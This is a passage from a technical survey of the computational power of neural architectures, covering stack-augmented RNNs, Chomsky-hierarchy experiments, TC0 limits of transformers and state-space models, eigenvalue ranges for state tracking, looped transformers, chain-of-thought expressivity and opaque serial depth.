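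For a Turing machine with Q states and G tape symbols, the network has 2G + ⌈log2 Q⌉ + QG + 19 units. Chung and Siegelmann apply this to a small universal machine with six states and four symbols, which gives 8 + 3 + 24 + 19 = 54 units. Setting p = 2 is enough, and a tape unit then needs only 6 bits because each symbol takes one base-8 digit. The same method with unbounded precision and no outside stacks gives 40 units, compared with 886 in the 1995 design.

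The network makes three updates for each step of the machine it was built to simulate, regardless of tape length. Simulating other machines on the 54-unit universal network is much slower, because the small universal machine it implements takes on the order of T^6 steps to simulate T steps of another machine. A 1,000-step program could therefore take around 10^18 steps. Chung and Siegelmann show that a larger universal machine reduces the time to order T log T, in a version of the network that adds units as it runs.

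The weights and the 54 units stay the same throughout a run, and only the stacks grow. But pushing and popping are all-or-nothing operations, and gradient descent, the standard training method, requires operations that respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. Chung and Siegelmann leave open how to train their network.

*Neural Turing Machines* (2014) makes the opposite trade-off. Its network, the controller, reads and writes a memory matrix through "heads" that spread their attention over all the rows, for example with 90% of the weight on one row and 10% on another. This makes the whole system smooth, so gradient descent can train it. But the matrix has a fixed number of rows. With 128 rows of 20 numbers at 32 bits each, it holds 81,920 bits. At finite precision the Neural Turing Machine is therefore a finite automaton rather than a Turing machine, as *The Surprising Computational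 Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) also observes.

Trainable stacks give recurrent networks memory that can grow. The 2022 paper combines a recurrent network with a stack that follows many possible sequences of pushes and pops at once. It proves that this combination, taking one step per symbol, can recognise every *context-free* language, meaning every language that an automaton with one stack can recognise if it may guess its moves. The combination can also recognise the set of strings that several context-free languages share, which a single ordinary stack cannot always do.

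### The Chomsky-hierarchy experiments

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network's kind of memory predicts what it learns. The hierarchy, which Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, ranks languages by the machine needed to recognise them. The regular languages are at the bottom, followed by the context-free ones and then the *context-sensitive* ones, which need only a tape limited by the input length. The languages that Turing machines can recognise are at the top.

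The study trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. The networks had to turn one string into another, for example by reversing it, since there is no general way to choose enough incorrect strings for a yes-or-no task. Training strings had up to 40 symbols and test strings had 41 to 500. For each design and task, Delétang and colleagues took the best of ten random starting points and counted a score of at least 90% of output symbols correct as success. Besides simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, they tested simple networks with a trainable stack (Stack-RNN) or tape (Tape-RNN), large enough never to fill up. The number of tasks solved at each level was:

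| Level (number of tasks) | Simple RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (4) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Context-free, without guessing (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Context-sensitive (7) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The recurrent networks mostly match the theory. Reversing a string requires a stack, and both networks with added memory scored 100% on it. The simple network scored 62.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Duplicating a string or adding binary numbers requires a tape, and only the Tape-RNN succeeded at these tasks. The LSTM solved one context-sensitive task, sorting, which requires only a count of each symbol. The Tape-RNN scored 70.7% on sorting, so a more general memory did not always help. No network learned binary multiplication, which takes more steps than one pass over the input allows.

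Delétang and colleagues also examined the internal states of some of the networks. On parity, the simple network's states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol, though two would have been enough. On arithmetic with brackets, the Stack-RNN pushed its intermediate result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed, as a programmer would. Accuracy still fell slightly on longer inputs for some of the tasks that counted as solved, which Delétang and colleagues attribute to small errors that build up over many steps.

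A lack of bits does not explain the failures. A state of 100 numbers with 32 bits each holds 3,200 bits, and a string of 500 symbols from a two-letter alphabet takes 500, so a simple network of that size has room in principle to store and reverse every test string. Training did not find weights that do so at unseen lengths, though Delétang and colleagues accept that such weights may exist. The hierarchy seems to have been a better guide to which methods gradient descent finds than to which methods the network has room for.

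The transformers in the main experiments did not read back their own output, so they had no scratchpad. They solved only one of the regular tasks and scored 52.0% on parity. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the signals that mark each token's position, which take unfamiliar values beyond the training length. They tried five versions of these signals, and none solved the problem. The transformers' one success on a context-sensitive task was sorting, where they scored 91.9% and so still got about one output symbol in twelve wrong. Delétang and colleagues suggest that more data and larger transformers might never overcome these limits, but experiments on networks trained for a single task are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

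Later work has changed both the test and the networks. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) returns to the yes-or-no test that Delétang and colleagues avoided. *StackTrans* (2025) inserts trainable stacks between the layers of a transformer and includes the 2022 tasks among its benchmarks. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a flaw in the usual way of connecting a stack to a recurrent network. After a push or pop, the network cannot read the new top until the next symbol arrives, so its predictions lag one step behind the stack. The paper proposes connecting the stack directly to the output.

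## What transformers and state-space models compute without writing anything down

The transformers that failed on parity had no scratchpad, so they had to reach an answer within a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that if every number inside such a transformer has at most c·log n bits, for some constant c and input length n, one forward pass can decide only problems in TC0. Parity is in TC0, so this limit does not explain the failure, but it matters for harder kinds of bookkeeping.

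### A layer as a shallow circuit

A number with order log n bits can store a position in the input, but a single vector of such numbers cannot hold a copy of the whole input. A function of c·log2 n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can contain a table of its answers. Each possible input has an AND gate that outputs 1 only for that input, and each output bit has an OR gate that combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit should be 1. The circuit has depth 3, counting the NOT gates at the bottom, and its size is polynomial in n.

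Almost everything a transformer layer does is a function of one or two positions and fits into such a table. The exception is adding up numbers from all n positions, which threshold gates can do in some constant depth s. A layer then becomes the following circuit:

| Operation | Depth |
|---|---|
| Score every pair of positions | 3 |
| Add up the scores for each position | s |
| Divide each score by that total and multiply by the other position's vector | 3 |
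| Add up the results | s |
| Apply the small network at each position | 3 |

A transformer with d layers has a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where the 3 counts the levels that turn tokens into vectors. The input length n does not appear in this formula. The circuits are also uniform, since a Turing machine can print the circuit for length n while storing little more than n, the current layer and the current position.

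Changing a transformer's precision does not take it beyond TC0. With a constant number of bits, it drops to AC0, as Kolaitis and Sengupta report, because it can no longer average evenly over a long input. AC0 excludes parity, so no transformer with constant precision and constant depth computes parity at every input length. A lookup table for n-bit numbers would need 2^n rows, but Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) proves the same TC0 bound for precision far beyond what is practical. Unlimited precision made the recurrent networks of the 1990s universal only when combined with unlimited time, which a single forward pass does not have.

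### Five objects

Suppose a text says "swap balls 1 and 3, swap balls 3 and 5, swap balls 2 and 4" and so on, and then asks where ball 5 is. A simple recurrent network can answer by keeping the current arrangement in its state. The task is hard for transformers and state-space models with a fixed number of layers.

TC0 circuits can track rearrangements of up to four objects because the task breaks down into a series of simpler problems that resemble addition modulo a number, which the circuits can solve one after another. Rearrangements of five objects do not break down in this way, and David Barrington proved in 1989 that this makes tracking them one of the hardest problems in NC1. If TC0 ≠ NC1, which nobody has proved, no transformer of constant depth and logarithmic precision can track five balls through arbitrarily many swaps. If the two classes are equal, this argument fails, but that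 alone would not show that transformers learn the task.

More familiar tasks contain the same problem. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) translates it into chess by using fixed sequences of moves to permute five pieces, with each move given only as its start and target squares. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier. Following Python code that swaps entries of a list is another version of the problem.

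Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that a transformer cannot solve in a single pass, including solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Nearly all of these claims also depend on unproved separations between complexity classes. General planning is an exception, because it is PSPACE-complete and TC0 is provably smaller than PSPACE.

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result holds only for large enough n, and for the five balls n may have to be very large. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three levels, and a million take 20. If each level needs three layers, a 60-layer transformer has enough depth for a million swaps. The theorem therefore rules out a single network that works at every length, but not success on inputs that fit into a current context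 window. This does not show whether training would find such a solution.

### Recurrence that parallel circuits can flatten

A state-space model reads its input one token at a time and carries a state, so it looks as though it should track the balls as easily as a recurrent network does. Its update rule is

h_i = A_i·h_(i−1) + B_i·x_i

where x_i is the current input, h_i is the state, and A_i and B_i are matrices. Unlike the networks of the previous two sections, it applies no squashing function to the state between steps. Starting from h_0 = 0, the state after three tokens is therefore simply

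h_3 = A_3·A_2·B_1·x_1 + A_3·B_2·x_2 + B_3·x_3

Hardware can compute these terms in parallel, which makes such models fast to train but also lets a shallow circuit simulate them. In S4, an early design of this kind, A is the same at every step, so the products are powers of one matrix. In its successor Mamba, A depends on the input but is diagonal, so each diagonal entry of a product can be computed by multiplying ordinary numbers. Merrill and colleagues prove that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product at logarithmic precision. A model with a fixed number of these layers therefore stays in TC0, as a transformer does. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the bound to polynomially many bits of precision.

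The designers of these models argued in 2021 that linear state-space models can simulate any recurrent network. They allowed an unlimited number of layers, so their argument does not contradict the new bound.

Experiments by Merrill and colleagues agree with the theory. They tested models on composing the 60 rearrangements of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, a problem as hard as composing all 120. A simple recurrent network learned the task with one layer, but S4, Mamba and a transformer did not learn it with a fixed number of layers. Those three models also struggled with some easier tracking tasks that they might be able to compute in principle, so the TC0 bound cannot be the only obstacle. When Merrill and colleagues let A be a full matrix that depends on the input, a single layer learned the task. Products of such matrices can represent the rearrangements directly,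 and parallel hardware can still compute them by combining the matrices in pairs, as described above.

### Negative eigenvalues

Mamba also fails on parity, but for a different reason. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) extends an earlier result for diagonal models and traces the failure to the sign of the numbers in A.

A single number h is enough to track parity. It stays the same when the input is 0 and becomes 1 − h when the input is 1, so each 1 switches it between 0 and 1. The switch multiplies the old state by −1, but Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1. On a long run of 1s, a state with a non-negative multiplier moves in one direction, either towards a limit or without bound. Once rounding makes successive states equal, the state no longer depends on whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

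For a general matrix, the eigenvalues take the place of the multiplier. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches vectors along some direction, and a negative one also reverses them. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with finite precision and finitely many layers cannot compute parity at every length if all the eigenvalues of its matrices are real and non-negative. Unlike the result on five objects, this result does not depend on an unproved assumption.

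The repair requires no extra computation. In Mamba, each multiplier s becomes 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. Another model, DeltaNet, uses the matrix I − β·k·kᵀ, where I is the identity, k is a vector of length 1 computed from the current token, and β lies between 0 and 1. This matrix multiplies the part of the state along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. Replacing β with 2β lets this factor go as low as −1, which makes the matrix a reflection. If k is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, the reflection exchanges the first two entries of the state and leaves the other three in place, as swapping two balls does.

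Models with real diagonal matrices cannot count modulo 3, even if the entries can be negative, because on a constant input a one-layer model ends up alternating between at most two states. Counting modulo 3 needs a rotation by 120 degrees, which two reflections together can produce.

Grazzi and colleagues trained models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The table gives the best score from three runs, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. sLSTM is a recent non-linear variant of the LSTM.

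| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| sLSTM | – | 1.000 | 0.787 |

With brackets, the arithmetic task is no longer regular, and none of these models scored above 0.26.

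With five objects, the results depended on how many swaps a single token could represent. When every token was one swap or no change, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, whereas five layers with the original range worked only slightly beyond the training length. When a token could be any of the 120 rearrangements, every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30, although the training sequences had 32 tokens. This roughly matches the theory, because a rearrangement of five objects can take four swaps and a DeltaNet layer performs one reflection per token. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens let a five-layer model work well up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements.

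A more direct solution is to perform several reflections per token, as DeltaProduct (Siems and colleagues, 2025) does. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of reflections. Grazzi and colleagues prove that products of enough such matrices, with eigenvalues from −1 to 1, can recognise every regular language at finite precision. However, their construction may need a number of layers exponential in the number of automaton states. These matrices are also inefficient for erasing the state, since zeroing n entries takes n of them but only one diagonal matrix. Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, both from 2025, combine both types of matrix. RWKV-7's developers prove that it too can recognise every regular language.

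Widening the eigenvalue range has so far brought smaller gains on ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues pretrained DeltaNets with the wider range, at up to 1.3 billion parameters, without instability. These models predicted code and mathematics better than the unmodified ones, but their overall validation scores were slightly worse. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from 2026, uses Gated DeltaNet layers. The layer type alone does not determine whether a model can track state, because the original DeltaNet keeps its eigenvalues between 0 and 1.

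### Padding, depth and loops

A transformer can also do more hidden work before it answers. One way is to append meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, and use the vectors at those positions as working space. With polynomially many dots, the total length is still polynomial in n, so the circuit argument still applies and the model stays in TC0. This holds even if the model generates the dots one at a time, because a dot that is certain to come next carries no result from one pass to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that transformers with averaging hardmax attention and polynomial padding recognise exactly the languages in TC0. The dots allow more parallel work but add no depth, so they do not help with the five-ball problem if TC0 ≠ NC1.

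*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, proves that transformers whose depth grows in proportion to log n can recognise every regular language, including the one for five objects. They can also decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. By comparison, making a constant-depth transformer polynomially wider leaves it in TC0. The deeper transformers can be built by repeating the same block of layers, so the same weights work for every input length and only the number of repetitions changes.

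This is a *looped transformer*. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou and colleagues program one by hand so that its input holds both instructions and data, and each loop carries out an instruction. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), by Saunshi and colleagues, shows that loops can also simulate written reasoning steps one for one. The number of loops and the amount of padding together determine what the model can compute:

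| Hidden computation | Class reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constant depth | Within TC0 | One pass |
| Constant depth, polynomial padding | Exactly TC0 | More parallel work, no extra depth |
| Order log n loops, polynomial padding | Exactly TC1, which allows threshold circuits of depth order log n | 20 rounds for a million tokens, if one round handles each level |
| Polynomially many loops, polynomial padding | P | A long serial computation |

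Without padding, the model holds only n vectors of order log n bits each between loops, so even with unlimited loops it can compute no more than a Turing machine with about n·log n space.

### Loops against written steps

In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) show how hidden loops can replace written tokens. They simulate a Turing machine with a set of queues, removing the front symbol of each queue and adding a new one at the back at every step. An ordinary transformer can write one token per simulated step, but their looped transformer runs its block L times before each token, simulating one step per loop, so it writes only every L-th state.

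A loop can read only what the same loop stored at earlier tokens. In the third loop, for example, the model cannot look up a result that the first loop stored for an earlier token. Zhou and Lu therefore choose the queue lengths so that the front symbol always comes from the same loop. With L = 4 and a queue of nine symbols, the front symbol entered the queue eight steps ago, which is two tokens back in the same loop. In general, every queue length must leave remainder 1 when divided by L.

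For a machine that takes t steps and uses s squares of tape, a model with L loops has a context window of length of order s/L and writes of order t·s^(1/k)/L tokens. The designer chooses the constant k, and L may grow at most in proportion to s^(1/k). The precision and the number of weights stay constant. Loops therefore shorten both the window and the written record by a factor of L. They save no memory, because each loop keeps its own stored vectors and together these still hold the whole tape, and they save no serial work, because the block runs as often as before.

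The proof assumes that these stored vectors already contain the input when generation begins. Zhou and Lu do not account for loading them or show that reading a normal prompt would load them. They also conjecture, without experiments, that a large L would make the computation harder to learn, since ordinary next-token training would check only every L-th state.

In this simulation, each loop replaces one written step. Xu and Sato argue in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain-of-Thought and Latent Thought* (2026) that one loop can replace many written steps when a problem has a parallel structure, because a loop updates every position at once, whereas a written chain adds one token at a time. Tracking five balls through a million swaps takes about 20 rounds of pairwise combination, though each round has to process a million positions. A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap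 needs at least a million tokens. In Xu and Sato's analysis, written steps have a different advantage. Because the system can draw tokens at random, a chain can sample from a set of possible solutions or estimate how many there are, which a deterministic loop does not do.

### How much fits between two tokens

TC0 allows any constant depth, so it does not distinguish a model with 20 layers from one with 100. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduces a numerical measure, *opaque serial depth*, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that does not pass through a readable intermediate result, such as a written token. Each operation may combine at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes ⌈log2 n⌉ steps. The exact value is the minimum of this length over all circuits of reasonable size that compute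 the same function. That minimum is too hard to find, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, these bounds range from 4,490 serial steps for the version with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Even at the maximum input length, only 340 steps in the larger model's bound depend on that length. Most of the steps are additions inside matrix multiplications, so the bounds do not mean that the models take thousands of reasoning steps between tokens.

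Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define more precisely what counts as readable and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and an input of S tokens:

depth ≈ L·(4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

With 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, this gives a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the input length adds 60, and running all the layers twice per token doubles the original depth to 9,840. If the model feeds its final vector back as the next input for 1,000 steps, without writing any tokens, the depth is 4.92 million.

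The measure also separates non-linear from linear recurrence. A non-linear recurrent network has to process tokens in order, so its depth grows in proportion to the input length. Mamba also runs one token at a time in practice, but an equivalent parallel computation adds only a logarithmic amount of depth. DeltaNet adds a power of the logarithm, which is somewhat more than Mamba but far less than a non-linear network. If later tokens in a looped transformer can read vectors from any loop instead of only the matching one, its depth can also grow with the number of tokens, even though the model writes out every token.

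Among open-weight models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is a company statement, not an independent measurement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high value because of long chains of very small calculations, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition of depth.

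## What written intermediate steps add

A transformer can also gain serial computation by writing intermediate steps, without hidden loops. After writing each token, it runs the same weights again on the longer sequence, so a scratchpad of t tokens adds t passes, and each can use the result of the one before. A result that took every layer of one pass to compute enters the next pass at the bottom layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 60,000 layers in sequence.

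The written token is the only information that passes from the top layer back to the bottom, because each layer can read earlier positions only through the vectors that the layer below it produced there. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a useful scratchpad has to divide a problem into steps with short results.

### Five objects, one step at a time

Tracking five objects is easy to divide into steps. Suppose the objects start in the order 12345, and the input is an instruction to swap places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The model writes the arrangement after each swap: 32145, 32541, 34521.

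If each arrangement is a single token, the model needs only the last arrangement it wrote and the next swap in the input to write the next arrangement. There are 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case, and the small network inside one layer can store it. Attention only has to fetch the right swap. The number of layers doesn't depend on the number of swaps.

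The same method works for any finite automaton if the model writes one state per input symbol. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that for every regular language, some transformer decides membership of an input of length n by writing n + 1 tokens, one for each state and one for the answer. Transformers cannot decide every regular language in a single pass unless TC0 = NC1.

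### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is harder to simulate because it can overwrite its tape, whereas a transformer cannot change tokens it has already written. In work from 2019 and 2021, Jorge Pérez and colleagues solved this problem by having the model write a log of changes. For each step of the machine, the transformer takes one step and records the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. Their transformer had separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the method to the single-part design of current language models.

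For example, a machine can replace ab with cb on a tape with the symbols a, b and c. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) also uses this example. The machine scans to the right. If it reads a b just after an a, it steps back, changes the a to c and resumes scanning. On the input aab, it runs as follows.

| Step | State | Cell | Symbol read | Token written (new state, symbol, move) |
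|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scan | 1 | a | after-a, a, +1 |
| 2 | after-a | 2 | a | after-a, a, +1 |
| 3 | after-a | 3 | b | back, b, −1 |
| 4 | back | 2 | a | scan, c, 0 |
| 5 | scan | 2 | c | scan, c, +1 |
| 6 | scan | 3 | b | scan, b, +1 |
| 7 | scan | 4 | blank | halt, blank, 0 |

The sequence never contains the whole current tape. At each step, the model computes only the content of the cell under the head. Before step 5, for example, the moves are +1, +1, −1 and 0. They add up to 1, so the head is in cell 2, one cell to the right of its starting point. Steps 2 and 4 both wrote to that cell, and the later one wrote c, so the model reads c.

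Attention computes averages, so it returns the head's displacement h divided by the number of moves i. If h is 1 before both step 4 and step 5, the average move is 1/3 the first time and 1/4 the second. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the denominator with a *layer-norm hash*. The model also computes 1/i, forms the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and rescales it to length 1. The rescaling cancels i, so both steps produce (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2).

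Two such vectors have an inner product of 1 if the displacements are equal and less than 1 otherwise. The model uses this product as its attention score, which picks out earlier steps at the same cell. An extra term in the score favours later tokens, so the model retrieves the most recent write. If no step has written to the cell, the model reads the original input there, or a blank if the cell lies beyond the input. The small network then applies the machine's rule for the current state and symbol. After the machine halts, the model uses the same lookup to copy out the result, one token per symbol.

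### What different numbers of steps buy

Let CoT(t) be the class of languages that transformers with logarithmic precision can recognise with t(n) written tokens on inputs of length n. TIME and SPACE stand for what Turing machines can do within the given number of steps or tape squares, up to a constant factor. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n),

and that, apart from logarithmic factors, CoT(t) also lies within TIME(t² + n²). The left side is the simulation above. For the space bound, a Turing machine stores the written tokens and recomputes each pass, which takes only logarithmic extra space. The time bound comes from attention, since each of the n + t positions compares itself with at most n + t others.

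| Written tokens | What they make possible | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order log n | No known problem | L |
| Order n | All regular languages, and everything a Turing machine decides in linear time | Context-sensitive languages |
| Order n² | Deciding whether a directed path connects two points in a graph | Order n² space |
| Polynomially many | Everything in P | P |

In the last row, transformers with polynomially many written steps recognise exactly the languages in P. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this was the first result to show that a type of transformer is equivalent to a standard complexity class. They add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. For an input of 10,000 tokens, a chain of n² tokens would be 100 million tokens long.

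Li and colleagues explain why logarithmically many steps add so little. For an input of about 1,000 symbols, a logarithmic chain might have ten tokens. If each token is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can try them all at once. It checks each chain by testing whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. The chain already supplies those earlier tokens, so all the tests can run in parallel. They use this argument to prove that a constant-depth transformer with a logarithmic chain stays in AC0 if its precision is constant, and in TC0 if it uses fixed-point numbers with logarithmically many bits. The second bound is tighter than L if TC0 ≠ L.

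The simulation uses the same weights for every input length, but it relies on several assumptions. Precision must grow in proportion to log(n + t) so that the model can represent every position in the sequence. Attention is averaging hardmax, and each position can attend only to earlier positions. If a position could attend to itself, its own head position would always match, and the search for the last write would find nothing useful.

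Merrill and Sabharwal's least standard assumption is *projected pre-norm*, which lets each layer apply a linear map to a vector before normalising it. Transformers commonly normalise the whole vector, but the hash requires rescaling a few chosen entries on their own. The upper limits do not depend on projected pre-norm, hardmax attention or the special masking, so they also apply to more ordinary transformers at the same precision.

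### Constant precision and circuits

Li and colleagues keep the precision constant and let the vectors' width grow in proportion to log n, which is enough to give every position its own label. Their model evaluates a circuit by writing the value of one gate per token.

Suppose gate 3 is NOT x1, gate 4 is x2 AND gate 3, and the input is x1 = 0, x2 = 1. The model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4. The positional encoding, which marks each token's place, also contains the next gate's type and the addresses of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and the feedforward network combines them. A transformer with a constant number of layers can therefore evaluate any circuit with S gates, however deep, by writing on the order of S tokens.

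With polynomially many steps, Li and colleagues' transformers recognise exactly P/poly, the class that the real-weight recurrent networks of the 1990s recognised in polynomial time. In both cases, the extra power over P comes from building in a separate circuit for each input length. Li and colleagues' result therefore concerns a family of transformers, while Merrill and Sabharwal's uses one set of weights at growing precision. Li and colleagues' construction also takes order n steps to recognise a regular language, since each step of an automaton is a circuit of constant size.

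The position labels are essential at constant precision. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, study transformers with softmax attention, floating-point numbers of fixed size and no positional encodings. They show that a formula in a simple logic can produce the same output as such a transformer without feeding any tokens back, so written steps add no power in this setting. Rounding limits how high attention can count, as it does for a recurrent network's counter. The model can accept strings with exactly five a's, but it cannot decide whether a string has more a's than b's. If it never stops writing, its output eventually repeats a cycle in which no token occurs twice. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction works without positional encodings only because its growing precision lets each position i compute a distinct fraction 1/i.

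### Training with and without written steps

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks in three ways. A "base" model learned to output only the final answer, while a "cot" model learned to write the intermediate results first. A "hint" model learned to output the intermediate results at the input positions, so it received the same information during training but could not use those results as input. If the cot model does better than the hint model, the richer training data alone cannot explain the difference.

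For the five-object task, the models had to combine a series of rearrangements, each written as five numbers from 1 to 5, and the intermediate results were the running products. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from random guessing among five numbers. With them, even shallow transformers solved the task. Written steps also gave large gains on repeated squaring modulo a prime and on circuit evaluation, two other tasks that researchers believe to be inherently serial. Addition modulo 7 does not need serial computation. Shallow hint models handled moderately long inputs on that task, but cot models did much better on long ones.

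During the test, the models with written steps received the correct chain up to each point and predicted the next token, rather than generating the whole chain themselves. An example counted as correct only if every prediction was right. A model that passed would also write the whole chain correctly on its own if it always picked its most likely token, because each correct choice would give it the same preceding text it received in the test. A more serious limitation is that Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each input length, so the experiments do not show whether a model that learned the task at one length can perform it at another.

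### Where a short scratchpad cannot suffice

Both constructions show that a certain number of steps is enough. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how many are necessary. In their model, each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. They prove that such a model needs a scratchpad of length at least proportional to n to compute the parity of n bits, so writing the parity after every bit is optimal up to a constant factor.

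An attention head that reads one position at a time can compute some functions that depend on all n bits in one pass, because the input determines which position it reads. To compute the AND of n bits, the head can attend to a 0 if there is one, and the bit it reads is the answer.

Amiri and colleagues show that the scratchpad must grow at least in proportion to the input length n for the model to compute parity. Their proof relies on the fact that the input bits determine where each attention head attends. For example, a head that attends to 0s will always attend to the position it prefers if we fix a 0 there. Fixing a small fraction of the input bits can control all the heads in this way, after which each internal vector depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with n. If the scratchpad has g tokens, fixing a further number of bits proportional to g determines every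 written token and the final answer. If g grows more slowly than n, most of the input bits are still free at that point. Flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on some inputs.

Regular languages in AC0 therefore need no scratchpad, and all others need one of linear length. The five-object task is outside AC0, so it needs order n steps. Amiri and colleagues also prove that multiplication, finding the median and deciding whether a path exists in a graph each need a scratchpad whose length is at least linear in the size of the problem. None of these bounds relies on an unproved assumption such as TC0 ≠ NC1. They hold even if the designer chooses a different transformer for each input length, as long as the numbers of layers and heads stay bounded.

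The theorem does not carry over to deployed models, because softmax attention can average over many positions and some transformer designs compute parity in a single pass. Experiments suggest that the limit still matters in practice. Amiri and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on parity with strings of up to 500 bits and kept only every k-th step of the scratchpad. The models succeeded up to about k = 3, so they could shorten the chain only by a constant factor. Scratchpads of dots helped much less, even when they were much longer than the input. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, wrote chains of at least linear length on parity, although this does not show that they needed chains that long.

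Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits also give lower bounds on chain length for transformers with softmax attention at logarithmic precision. A transformer needs a chain of at least roughly n² tokens for a problem that takes a Turing machine about n⁴ steps, and order n³ tokens for one that requires n³ squares of tape. General planning is PSPACE-complete, so unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial number of written steps is enough to solve every case.

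### How close the constructions are to real models

Real models use softmax attention and numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Brösamle and Eckstein compare how far several constructions differ from real models in these respects. In the table below, t is the number of steps the Turing machine takes on a given input, T is a limit on t that the designer sets in advance, and the entries are orders of growth.

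| Construction | Depth | Width | Bits per number | Written steps | Parameters | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Constant | Constant | log T | t | Constant | Hardmax |
| Li and colleagues | Constant | log T | Constant | t log t | T(log T)² | Softmax |
| Jiang and colleagues (2026) | Constant | Constant | T | Exponential in t | Constant | Softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log T | log T | log log T | t | (log T)³ | Softmax |

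No row combines softmax with a fixed network, fixed precision and a chain of reasonable length. Li and colleagues' construction comes close, but its positional encodings contain the whole circuit, so the number of parameters grows faster than the computation they support. It also relies on rounding to turn softmax weights into exact 0s and 1s. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that a given model can therefore fail if its precision is too high.

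Jiang and colleagues' transformer uses softmax and the same weights for every input. It simulates a machine whose only memory is a few counters. Such a machine can be exponentially slower than a Turing machine, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's first recurrent network. The transformer's precision grows only logarithmically with the length of its chain of thought, but that chain is exponentially long in the Turing machine's running time, so the number of bits still grows in proportion to that time.

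Merrill and Sabharwal's construction has short chains and a fixed network, and its requirement of order log T bits sounds mild. The difficulty is in the constant. Their hash represents displacement h by the direction of the vector (h, 1), and for large h neighbouring directions are almost the same. The inner product for a correct match exceeds the one for a neighbouring cell by only about 1/(2h⁴), which is five billionths at h = 100. Brösamle and Eckstein calculated where rounding first makes the wrong cell score higher than the right one:

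| Number format | First error |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 | Position 7, confused with 6 |
| 16-bit (fp16) | Position 8, confused with 7 |
| 32-bit | Position 61, confused with 60 |
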